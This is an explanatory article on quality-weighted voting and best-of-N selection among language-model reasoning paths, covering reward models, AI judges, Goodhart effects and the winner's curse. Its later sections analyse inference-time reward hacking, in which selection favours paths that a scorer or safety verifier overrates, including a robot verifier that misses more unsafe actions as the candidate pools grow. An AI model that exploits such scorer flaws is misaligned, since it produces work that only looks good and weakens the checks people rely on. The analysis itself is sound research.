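# Quality-weighted voting among reasoning paths, and how its scores can be gamed

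## How does a quality-weighted vote choose among reasoning paths?

Quality-weighted voting chooses a single answer from a language model's many attempts at the same question. A scorer gives each attempt a number meant to reflect its quality, and the answer whose attempts have the largest total score wins. The method is a form of test-time scaling, which means using extra computation while a model answers rather than while it learns. It suits questions with a short, definite answer, so much of the research uses mathematics problems. Two simpler rules use only the counts or only the scores, choosing either the most common answer or the answer from the highest-scored attempt.

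### Sampling and the majority vote

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a number $u_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The textbook by Xiao and Zhu (2026), *Foundations of Large Language Models*, gives the usual formula for the chance that $v$ comes next:

$$P(v)=\frac{e^{u_v/T}}{\sum_{v'}e^{u_{v'}/T}}$$

At a low temperature $T$, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, and at a higher $T$ it picks other tokens more often. Because the model samples tokens randomly, asking the same question twice can produce two different chains of written steps. Each chain, ending in a final answer, is a reasoning path. A small program then extracts the answer, for instance the number that follows "The answer is". Raising the temperature makes the paths more varied but may make the average path worse.

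Varied paths help because a model that usually fails may sometimes succeed. If each path is right with probability 0.2, and the paths are independent, the probability that at least one of ten paths is right, called the coverage, is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 0.89. Coverage is little use on its own, because the user wants one answer and the system has to pick it. Only a few domains have a checker that can certify a right answer, such as a proof assistant or an answer key. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that in all other domains, the selection rule determines the accuracy a system delivers.

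The simplest selection rule is the majority vote, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced under the name self-consistency. Write $a_i$ for the final answer of path $i$, $N$ for the number of paths, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ for a quantity that equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rule returns

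$$\hat a_{\text{majority}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]$$

The rule is based on the idea that different lines of sound reasoning tend to reach the same answer, while mistakes lead to many different ones. Using this rule with 40 paths per question, PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, scored 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It had scored 56.5% with a single path, generated by always choosing the most likely token.

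Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each path by the probability the model had given its text, and accuracy fell to 59.9%. A path's raw probability shrinks with every token, so long paths hardly counted. Correcting for length brought accuracy to 74.1%, about the same as plain counting, because the corrected probabilities were nearly equal.

### From counting to weighing

Li, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, supplied one. Their worry was the question on which most paths go astray and a minority reason soundly. They trained a verifier, a smaller language model that reads a question and a path and outputs the probability that the path leads to the right answer. Their "voting verifier" adds up these probabilities behind each answer. With $s_i$ for the score of path $i$ and $w_i$ for its weight, the weighted vote is

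$$\hat a_{\text{weighted}}=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],\qquad w_i=s_i$$

Best-of-N drops the adding-up and returns the answer of the single highest-scored path:

$$\hat a_{\text{best}}=a_{i^*},\qquad i^*=\arg\max_i s_i$$

Suppose five paths answer 12, 12, 12, 15 and 15, with scores 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.8. The majority vote returns 12, the answer of three of the five paths. The weighted vote returns 15, because the scores for 15 sum to 1.7 and those for 12 sum to 1.4. Best-of-N also returns 15, because the path with the highest score, 0.9, gave that answer.

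The majority vote, the weighted vote above and best-of-N are all cases of one rule, which gives each path the weight $w_i=s_i^{\,p}$, where the scores $s_i$ are positive. At $p=0$ every weight is 1, so the rule is the majority vote. At $p=1$ it is the weighted vote. As $p$ grows, the top path's weight becomes an ever larger multiple of each other path's weight, until it exceeds all the others combined and the rule becomes best-of-N.

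| Power $p$ | Total for 12 | Total for 15 | Answer returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 2.05 | 1.84 | 12 |
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.70 | 15 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.45 | 15 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.456 | 15 |

The winning answer changes at a power $p$ just under 0.7. At $p=10$, the path with a score of 0.9 has about three quarters of the total weight.

Published methods differ in how they turn scores into weights. *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) replaces each score with the path's rank $r$, where 1 is the best, and uses the weight $(N-r+1)^p$. With ranks, it doesn't matter whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0.4 to 0.6. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) keeps the scores but makes the weights proportional to $e^{s_i/\tau}$. A very large $\tau$ gives the majority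 vote and a $\tau$ near zero gives best-of-N. The same scores can therefore produce different answers, depending on how they are converted to weights. In the five-path example, $\tau=1$ returns 12, by 4.79 to 4.69, and $\tau=0.5$ returns 15, by 11.00 to 7.66.

If 12 is correct, the two paths ending in 15 are false positives, and the weighted vote has rejected a right answer that plain counting would have returned. Best-of-N is more vulnerable to false positives, because a single one with the top score makes it return a wrong answer. If the second path for 15 had scored 0.3 instead of 0.8, the weighted vote would have returned 12, by 1.4 to 1.2, while best-of-N would still have returned 15.

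Weighting the vote helps when the scorer is good, sometimes a great deal. Li and colleagues drew 100 paths per question from OpenAI's code-davinci-002. On GSM8K, a majority vote scored 80.0%, choosing the path the verifier rated highest scored 65.9%, and weighting the vote by the verifier's ratings scored 82.3%. On CLUTRR, a set of puzzles about family relationships, the majority vote scored 43.8% and the verifier 95.9%, with or without a vote. The verifier was much better at judging kinship than arithmetic, but adding it to the vote improved accuracy on both.

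Gains are often much smaller. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compares voting methods on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, using the model's own stated confidence as the score. With 16 samples per question, accuracy was 78.59% for the majority vote, 77.75% for the most confident path and 79.05% for the weighted vote. An oracle that picks the right answer whenever at least one sample has it would have reached 87.19%, so weighting gained about half a point over the majority vote out of a possible 8.6.

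### Where the scores come from

An outcome reward model (ORM) is a trained verifier that gives one score to a complete solution. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a study from OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built theirs in the standard way, by sampling solutions to problems with known answers, marking each right or wrong by its final answer, and training a model to predict the mark. This labeling takes little effort, but it also marks a solution right when faulty reasoning happens to reach the correct answer. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step instead. Chen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) combined the two in *MAGICORE*, using a vote that weighted each answer by both its ORM and PRM scores.

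An AI judge is a language model instructed to grade, usually with no special training for it. The critic in *VecCISC* (2026) reads the question, the path and the answer and returns a number from 0 to 1, which is used in a weighted vote. A judge can also write a critique in words. Xiao and Zhu describe getting a number from such a judge by taking the probability that its verdict begins with "Correct".

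*PRISM* (2026) uses a more elaborate scheme. The judge labels every step +1, 0 or −1 and gives a verdict on the final answer. A formula then keeps the path's score below 0.3 if the verdict is "incorrect" and at 0.5 or above if it is "correct", so good steps cannot raise a rejected path's score to that of an accepted one. Good steps can still affect the vote, because two rejected paths with the same answer, each scoring 0.29, would together outweigh one accepted path at 0.5.

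Judges' scores may also bunch together. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), 139 of the 180 scores that a judge gave to attempts at computer tasks lay between 0.45 and 0.55. The median gap between the best and second-best attempts at a task was 0.049. When raw scores are this close, a weighted vote behaves almost like a majority vote, while best-of-N depends entirely on the small differences.

Tests and formal checkers return either pass or fail. If a pass scores 1 and a fail scores 0, the weighted vote becomes a majority vote among the paths that passed, and raising the scores to any positive power doesn't change this. When several paths pass, best-of-N needs another way to break the tie. A proof assistant's verdict on a formal proof is about as reliable as a score can be, but a wrong program can still pass a finite set of software tests.

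Measuring the model's own confidence takes almost no extra computation. Taubenfeld and colleagues compared three measures: the length-corrected probability of the path, a rating that the model states in words or digits, and "P(True)", the probability the model gives to the token for "correct" when asked to grade its own path. Across nine models and four sets of reasoning questions, P(True) worked best. On average, a vote among ten paths weighted by P(True) was as accurate as a majority vote among 18.6 paths. Kang and colleagues use self-certainty, which measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from an even spread over the whole vocabulary, averaged along the path. Picking the path with the highest self-certainty did worse than the majority vote on mathematics problems with clear answers, so they combined the two methods.

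Some scorers rate coherence or faithfulness, which are assumed to go along with correctness, although a path can have either and still be wrong. Coherence means that the steps follow from one another. It is often scored together with other properties. For example, one prompt in *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) has the judge give each step a single score for mathematical accuracy, "logical coherence" and efficiency. Faithfulness means that the written steps reflect how the model actually reached its answer. Anthropic's *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) describes this as an unsolved problem and reports that models very often make decisions based on factors that their written reasoning leaves out.

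### How a process reward model learns

A PRM needs a label for every step, which people can provide. Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark steps as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They favored wrong solutions that their current best PRM had rated highly, since those were sure to contain a step the PRM had misjudged. In training, they used the labels only up to the first mistake.

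The resulting PRM, used for best-of-N, solved 78.2% of a test sample from MATH, a set of harder problems, and beat both the ORM and the majority vote at every number of paths tested. The comparison with the ORM was not fully controlled because the two had different training sets, but the PRM also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data. Lightman and colleagues also tried a vote weighted by the PRM's scores, and it made no noticeable difference. Together with Li and colleagues' GSM8K result, this suggests that counting votes helps most when the scorer is weak.

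Human labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them with rollouts. A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many of those attempts reach the known answer. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, used eight completions per step. A "hard" label counts the step as correct if any of the eight succeeds, and a "soft" label is the fraction that succeed.

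Rollouts can mislabel a step because they measure how likely it is to lead to a correct answer, not whether the step itself is correct. A model can recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one. In best-of-8 tests averaged over seven benchmarks, the Qwen team's first PRMs scored 65.5% with hard labels and 64.4% with soft ones, both below the 66.2% from a majority vote over the same eight paths. The team then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and an AI judge agreed on where the error was. A PRM of the same size trained on the filtered data scored 67.6%.

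### From step scores to a path score

A PRM scores each step, so its scores have to be reduced to one number per path before the vote. If the step scores are $r_1,\dots,r_n$, the common choices are the last score $r_n$, the minimum $\min_t r_t$ and the product $\prod_t r_t$. Some systems use the average. Lightman and colleagues used the product, treating each score as the probability that the step is correct and the product as the probability that all the steps are correct.

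How the step scores are combined can reverse a ranking. For example, one path might have ten steps that each score 0.95, and another might have three steps that each score 0.9. The minimum and the last score both rank the longer path higher, by 0.95 to 0.90. The product ranks the shorter one higher, by 0.73 to 0.60, because every extra step lowers the product even when that step is probably correct. If one middle step of the longer path drops to 0.1, the path's product falls to 0.06 and its minimum to 0.1, but its average is still 0.87 and its last score is still 0.95.

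The best way to combine step scores depends on how the PRM was trained. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked clearly better for several PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product and the minimum worked better for those trained on labels from people or an AI judge. Their explanation is that a rollout-trained score already estimates the chance of finishing correctly from that step, so multiplying the scores counts the same chance repeatedly, whereas the last score is based on the whole solution.

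### Use in laboratories

Developers of leading models have reported using scorers in this way, mostly to raise benchmark results. In February 2025 Anthropic described tests of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. Using computation equal to 256 independent samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them, the system scored 84.8%. Its score kept improving past the point where majority voting levelled off. Anthropic did not include the method in the released product.

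Three months later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and included "high compute" results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software. The system made several attempts in parallel, discarded those that broke the visible tests, and used an internal scoring model to choose from the rest. Opus 4's score rose from 72.5% to 79.4%, and Sonnet 4's rose from 72.7% to 80.2%. These figures do not separate the effect of the tests from the effect of the scoring model.

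Software repairs and written proofs have no short final answer that a program could count, so a scorer has to choose among them without a vote. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) pairs a proof-writing model with a trained proof verifier. With extra computation at test time, it reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. Google DeepMind (2026) described Aletheia, a mathematics agent whose verifier passes a solution, sends it back for small repairs, or has the generator start again.

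## Why can picking the top-scored path get worse as more paths are drawn?

The accuracy of best-of-N is the chance that the top-scored path is correct. The top-scored path among four is usually an ordinary one, but among ten thousand it has one of the most extreme scores the model's paths can get. A scorer that is reliable on ordinary paths may be wrong about extreme ones. Accuracy can then fall as N grows, even as coverage rises and the pool almost certainly contains a correct path.

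### Goodhart's law and the winner's curse

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) quotes the usual modern wording of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In best-of-N, the measure is the score. As N grows, the scorer and the model stay the same but the selection becomes stricter, so the result depends increasingly on the scorer being right about rare paths.

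Gao and colleagues distinguish several kinds of Goodhart effect, two of which matter for best-of-N. "Regressional" Goodhart comes from noise. If a score is true quality plus a random error, picking the highest score partly means picking a large error in that path's favor. "Extremal" Goodhart comes from scoring answers outside the range the scorer learned from. A reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

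The noise effect has an older name, the winner's curse, which *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies to best-of-N. In an auction where every bidder estimates the value of the same item, the highest estimate wins and is probably too high, so the winner tends to overpay. Similarly, part of the top-scored path's score probably comes from the scorer's error.

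The winner's curse does not by itself make the chosen path worse. Suppose every path has a true quality of 0.5 and the scorer's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The top score then averages about 0.65 with ten paths and 0.82 with a thousand, so it becomes a much worse estimate of quality, but the chosen path's true quality stays at 0.5. For accuracy to fall, the paths with the very highest scores have to be worse than those with merely high scores.

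### An example with one bad path in two hundred

Suppose 60% of a model's paths are correct. Another 39.5% are wrong, and the scorer ranks them all below every correct path. The remaining 0.5% are also wrong, but the scorer ranks them above all the others.

Best-of-N succeeds when the pool contains none of the overrated paths and at least one correct path. The chance of avoiding the overrated paths is $0.995^N$. From this we subtract $0.395^N$, the chance that every path is an ordinary wrong one:

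$$P_N=0.995^N-0.395^N$$

| Paths drawn | Coverage | Chance of an overrated path in the pool | Best-of-N success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 0.5% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 84.0% | 1.0% | 83.4% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 3.0% | 96.7% |
| 30 | over 99.9% | 14.0% | 86.0% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 39.4% | 60.6% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 77.8% | 22.2% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0.7% |

Six paths are the best choice. With 100 paths, the system does about as well as with one but uses a hundred times the compute. With 1,000, it almost always returns a wrong answer.

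Ordinary tests would make this scorer look excellent. It ranks a random correct path above a random wrong one almost 99% of the time. Checking 100 paths by hand would probably not reveal the fault either, because there is a 61% chance that none of them is overrated.

### The declines of 2021 and 2022

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) reported an early example of this decline in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI study that introduced GSM8K. They trained a 6-billion-parameter verifier on 100 sampled solutions per problem, then used it to choose from increasingly large pools of solutions to new problems. Accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall. They suggested that a wide enough search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly.

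Cobbe and colleagues also let several of the top-ranked solutions vote. With 100 solutions, letting only the top three to five vote worked best, and with 3,200, letting about 30 vote worked best. This fits their explanation, since a vote among 30 can overrule one bad solution at the top, but more voters may also help because a larger pool contains more good solutions. These results all come from one kind of verifier on one set of problems.

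Gao and colleagues studied the effect systematically and with much larger pools. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of human judgment and called its score the "gold" score. This model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then ran best-of-N on the proxy's score and checked each winner's gold score. As N grew, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

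They found that a simple formula fits the gold score $R$:

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far selection has shifted the responses from the model's usual ones, $\alpha$ sets the initial gain and $\beta$ sets how strongly the curve bends down. The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. Because $d$ depends on the logarithm of $N$, it grows slowly, from 1.2 at $N=10$ to 1.9 at 100, 2.4 at 1,000 and 3.2 at 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula after seeing results for pools of up to 1,000 responses, then tested its predictions on pools of up to 60,000.

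Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also reduced the damage. When a larger model wrote the responses, the gold score started higher but peaked at almost the same $d$, so the turning point in these experiments depended mainly on the scorer. The study is limited as evidence about reasoning paths because its gold standard was another reward model, and it measured how much people would like a response to a general request, not whether a chain of steps reaches the right answer.

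### Random noise is not enough

Gao and colleagues pointed out that noise of the simplest kind cannot explain their curves. Let true quality $X$ follow a normal distribution, and let the score $S$ be $X$ plus independent normal noise $Z$ with an average of zero. The expected quality of a response with score $s$ is then

$$E[X\mid S=s]=E[X]+(s-E[X])\,\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

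If quality and noise have equal variance, half of any extra score reflects real quality on average. A noisier scorer makes that share smaller but never negative, so a higher score still means higher expected quality, and drawing more responses would always help. They concluded that either the noise had a different shape or something else caused the fall in quality, and they expected extremal Goodhart to be the main cause.

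The same holds when paths are simply correct or wrong. Let a fraction $p$ of paths be correct. Let correct paths score higher than wrong ones by $\Delta$ on average, and give both groups normal noise with the same standard deviation $\sigma$. If $m$ is the midpoint between the two average scores, the odds that a path with score $s$ is correct are

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta\,(s-m)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

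These odds rise with $s$ and have no upper limit. Drawing more independent paths raises the top score, so the success rate climbs toward 100%. The climb is very slow with a poor scorer, but it never reverses.

### A formula for the largest useful pool

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, start from equal normal noise and nevertheless predict a decline. They consider a pool of $n$ candidates, of which exactly one is correct. The best of the $n-1$ wrong candidates has benefited from luck, and its score is on average about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(n-1)}$ above that of a typical wrong candidate. The correct candidate is alone in its group and gets no such bonus. Setting the bonus equal to the gap $\Delta$ gives their largest useful pool:

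$$\hat n=1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

If the gap equals the noise, $\hat n$ is between 2 and 3. It is about 8 if the gap is twice the noise and about 91 if the gap is three times the noise, so a modest improvement in the scorer appears to allow a much larger search.

The prediction assumes that every pool has one correct candidate, so a larger pool adds only wrong ones. In best-of-N, a larger pool adds correct candidates too. If 60% of a model's paths are correct, a pool of 100 has about 60 correct ones, and the luckiest of these also gets a bonus to its score.

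Even under the assumption, accuracy is still well above chance at $\hat n$. When the gap is 2.33 times the noise, $\hat n$ is about 16. With one correct and fifteen wrong candidates, the correct one has the top score about 70% of the time, while a random pick would find it 6% of the time. Dalal and colleagues describe their assumption as the hardest case, so $\hat n$ is a cautious estimate of how large a pool is safe, not the point where search starts to do harm.

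Their experiments used beam search, which scores a path while it is still being written. With a beam width of $k$, the system extends each of $k$ partial paths in $k$ different ways and keeps the $k$ highest-scoring of the $k^2$ candidates. The scorer was either a PRM or perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model that wrote it. More probable text scored higher. They tested three models on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

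| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

The choice of scorer clearly mattered, but the results are a weak test of the formula. Dalal and colleagues did not measure $\Delta$ or $\sigma$. They inferred from the results that $\hat n$ was about 2 for perplexity and at least 16 for the PRM. Width 4 was the widest they could run, and the PRM was still helping at that width. The two declines under perplexity are also fairly small compared with the standard errors at width 4, which were 3.4 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral.

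If those declines are real, equal noise does not explain them. Beam search selects at every step and builds all later candidates from the ones it kept, so a bad early choice can harm all of them. The steps to which a model assigns the highest probability may also be wrong more often than its average step.

### The top of the score range decides

A proposition that Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proved in October 2026 gives the general rule. Let $\eta(s)$ be the precision at score $s$, meaning the fraction of paths with that score that are correct, and let $M_N$ be the highest score among $N$ independent paths. Best-of-N succeeds with probability

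$$P_N=E[\eta(M_N)]$$

As $N$ grows, $M_N$ moves toward the top of the score range, so the success rate approaches the precision there, if the precision has a limit. A test that only passes or fails paths doesn't rank the ones it passes, so its limit is the precision among all of them. The example with the overrated paths has three bands of scores, with a precision of 0 in the lowest, 1 in the middle and 0 at the top, so Iyengar's formula for scores in bands gives a success rate of exactly $0.995^N-0.395^N$.

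With a very large pool, best-of-N beats a single path only if the precision at the top, meaning the share of the highest-scored paths that are correct, is higher than the model's ordinary accuracy. When the scores of correct and incorrect paths have equal normal noise, this precision is 100%, so accuracy can't fall.

A small change to the noise is enough to reverse the result. Suppose again that 60% of paths are correct. Let correct paths have an average score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and let wrong paths have an average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. Precision is 58% at a score of 0 and reaches 77% at a score of 2, but it drops to 47% at 4 and 16% at 5. Wrong paths score lower on average, but their scores are more spread out, so they outnumber correct paths at very high scores. The effect can be milder when the noise is the same for both groups but produces large errors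 much more often than a normal distribution does. In that case, the gap between the groups' averages stops mattering at extreme scores, and best-of-N ends up no better than a single path.

In Iyengar's data, all from public releases, how well picking the top-scored path works depends heavily on the scorer and the task. One scorer, Weaver, combines the scores of many weaker verifiers. On 500 MATH problems, taking the path with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy for pools of 4 to 64 paths, well above the roughly 81% from selecting with AI judges. On GPQA the same method reached only about 43%, less than the 46% to 49% from a single call to one judge. Weaver's top scores were therefore not very reliable on GPQA, but this result doesn't show that accuracy fell as the pool grew. On software repairs from SWE-bench Verified, taking the attempt with the highest score beat every fixed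 pass mark that Iyengar tried, for pools of 2 to 16 attempts.

The proposition is harder to use for forecasting because it depends on the rarest scores. When Iyengar replaced the observed extremes of the SWE-bench scores with those of a normal distribution, a forecast that had been 5 points too high became 7 points too low. A simple curve fitted to small pools better predicted the results for larger pools. The proposition also applies to one question at a time, and average accuracy on a benchmark can rise while accuracy on some of its questions falls.

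### How many times can the curve turn?

The proposition gives the end point, and Khalaf and colleagues have a theorem about the route. They replace each score with its percentile $u$ among the model's paths. The winner's percentile then has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and if $q(u)$ is the average true quality at percentile $u$, the expected quality of the winner is

$$f(N)=\int_0^1 q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

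According to the theorem, $f$ either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once, so quality can improve steadily, decline steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Khalaf and colleagues call the third case reward hacking and the fourth "reward grokking". Their title for the theorem, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since a rise followed by a fall is only one of the four cases.

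The theorem also seems to be too general. It covers any bounded measure of quality, and a small change to the example with the overrated paths gives a curve that turns twice. Let the top 0.01% of paths be correct, and let the next 0.49% be the overrated wrong ones. The success rate becomes

$$0.995^N-0.395^N+1-0.9999^N$$

This falls from 97% at $N=6$ to 10% at $N=1{,}000$, then rises to 63% at $N=10{,}000$ and above 99% at $N=100{,}000$. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to one that changes with $N$. A narrower version holds, in which $f$ can't change direction more often than $q$ does. So if quality rises and then falls as the score increases, $f$ has at most one peak, and Khalaf and colleagues' method of tuning $N$ to find it makes sense.

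### How large can the loss be?

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask what an average error rate can guarantee. They write $\varepsilon^2$ for the average squared difference between score and true quality over the model's ordinary output. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good reference method by at most about

$$\frac{C}{N}+\varepsilon\sqrt N$$

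where $C$ is larger when the model rarely produces the responses the reference method would give. The first term shrinks with $N$ because a larger pool is more likely to contain a good path. The second grows because a larger pool is also more likely to contain a path that the scorer badly overrates.

They also prove a lower bound. For any pool size $N$ and any $\varepsilon$ up to 1/4, there is a case where best-of-N loses about $\varepsilon\sqrt N$, again ignoring logarithms. A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose the scorer overrates a fraction $1/N$ of the paths by $e$ and scores the rest correctly. The average squared error is then $e^2/N$, and setting this equal to $\varepsilon^2$ gives $e=\varepsilon\sqrt N$. A pool of $N$ paths contains at least one overrated path about 63% of the time. If $\varepsilon=0.05$ and scores run from 0 to 1, the error on an overrated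 path can be 0.5 when the pool has 100 paths and 1.0, the whole scale, when it has 400.

Huang and colleagues' bound describes the worst case. They choose the model and the scorer after fixing the pool size, so the bound doesn't imply that every scorer picks worse paths as the pool grows, or that any particular scorer keeps getting worse. But knowing a scorer's average error is not enough to make large pools safe, which is why they propose a more pessimistic selection rule.

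### Later experiments

Experiments since 2022 have found that results get worse in large pools with some scorers but not with others. Huang and colleagues ran best-of-N on GSM8K, using the reward model OASST to score solutions from several models. As the pool grew, accuracy rose and then fell, as it had for Cobbe and colleagues. Khalaf and colleagues repeated Gao and colleagues' design with small proxies and 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the true reward peaked and then fell, and where the proxy conflicted with the true reward throughout, it was best not to select at all. With Anthropic's learned scorer for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, results kept improving as the pool grew.

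In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...* (November 2026), Khattar, Liu and colleagues had the advantage of controlling the scorer's errors. They worked in simulation, using a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. At each decision, the model proposed up to 75 short sequences of actions. A physics simulator predicted each sequence's result and scored it for safety and progress, and the robot carried out the highest-scoring one. The researchers introduced errors into the predictions by adding noise to object positions or by making the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly.

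Over all 60 task cases and all three kinds of error, more candidates still helped. The robot completed the task safely in 43.8% of episodes with one candidate and 47.0% with 75, and the share with a safety violation fell from 10.3% to 9.1%. A perfect verifier would have brought these figures to 49.8% and 4.5%, so the verifier's errors removed about half of the possible gain in safe completion and most of the possible gain in safety.

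The declines appeared in particular groups of tasks. When the simulated arm responded too strongly, safe completion on the hardest tasks involving human safety fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. On one soda-handover task with noisy object positions, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Khattar and colleagues say they picked these cases because they show the effect. The first drop is 6 episodes out of 50 and the second is 4 out of 10, so chance may account for part of them.

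The evidence for a growing winner's curse is stronger. Khattar and colleagues counted the decisions in which the verifier predicted no violation but the chosen action caused one. In a subset of 40 task cases, under a rule that accepts only actions the verifier predicts to be safe, the count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 when object positions were noisy. Under the ordinary rule, it rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. The verifier missed more unsafe actions as the pool grew, even though the robot's overall results improved slightly.

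## How far can wrong scores move a weighted vote?

A single overrated path can decide best-of-N, but wrong scores change the outcome of a weighted vote only when they push a wrong answer's total past the correct answer's. How much error this takes depends on how many paths reach each of the two answers and on how the system turns scores into weights.

### Share times average score

Let $\pi_a$ be the share of a model's paths that end in answer $a$, and let $\mu_a$ be the average score of those paths. A path drawn at random ends in $a$ with probability $\pi_a$ and then adds $\mu_a$ on average, so its expected contribution to $a$ is $\pi_a\mu_a$. Over many independent paths, the average contribution settles at this value:

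$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i=a]\;\longrightarrow\;\pi_a\mu_a$$

In *Inference Scaling Laws*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) proved that the chance of the weighted vote returning any answer other than the one with the largest product shrinks exponentially as the number of paths, $N$, grows. The success rate on any one question therefore tends to either 100% or zero, unless two answers tie. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) has a similar proof for the majority vote, where only the shares matter.

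A wrong answer $w$ beats the correct answer $c$ in the long run when $\pi_w\mu_w>\pi_c\mu_c$, or equivalently when

$$\frac{\mu_w}{\mu_c}>\frac{\pi_c}{\pi_w}$$

Suppose 45% of the paths give the correct answer, 30% give the same wrong answer, and the other 25% are spread over answers too rare to matter. The correct answer wins the majority vote. But if the correct paths have an average score of 0.55 and the paths to the popular wrong answer average 0.9, the weighted totals are 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475 and 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, so the wrong answer wins the weighted vote. Its paths score 1.64 times as high on average, which outweighs the correct answer being 1.5 times as common.

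The margin is narrow, so the error becomes clear only when there are many paths. If every path gets the average score for its answer, the chance of returning the correct answer is roughly as follows.

| Paths drawn | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 36% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 12% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 0.01% |

Scores that run from 0 to 1 limit the effect of overrating, because an answer's share of the paths times their average score can't exceed that share. If correct paths average 0.8, a wrong answer needs more than 80% as many paths as the correct one to win, even if all its paths score 1. This protection weakens when the scorer also underrates correct paths, which can do as much damage as overrating wrong ones. If correct paths average 0.2, a wrong answer with just over a fifth as many paths can win.

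Steeper weights weaken the protection too. If the system squares the scores in the 45% and 30% example, the wrong answer's advantage per path grows from 1.64 to 2.68, so the wrong answer could win with 17% of the paths.

A scorer can give correct solutions higher scores on average and still make the weighted vote lose a question that the majority vote would have won. In the example above, if the scattered 25% of paths score 0.05, the wrong paths average 0.51 and the correct ones 0.55, but the weighted vote still picks the wrong answer. The informal remark by Wu and colleagues that weighting raises the limit on accuracy as long as the scorer is better than random, in this average sense, is therefore too strong. In their experiments on mathematics problems, weighting did consistently beat counting, so their scorer must have corrected more of the majority vote's errors than it introduced.

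### Accidents average out, but biases do not

Random errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it leave $\mu_a$ unchanged, so they don't affect the limit when the weights are raw scores. Errors that only raise scores matter little if they are rare. In the earlier example where the scorer overrates 0.5% of the paths, best-of-N almost always fails with 1,000 paths. A weighted vote would almost always succeed, because the overrated paths could add at most 0.005 to a wrong answer's product, while the 60% of paths that are correct would add 0.3 to the correct answer's product even if their scores averaged only 0.5.

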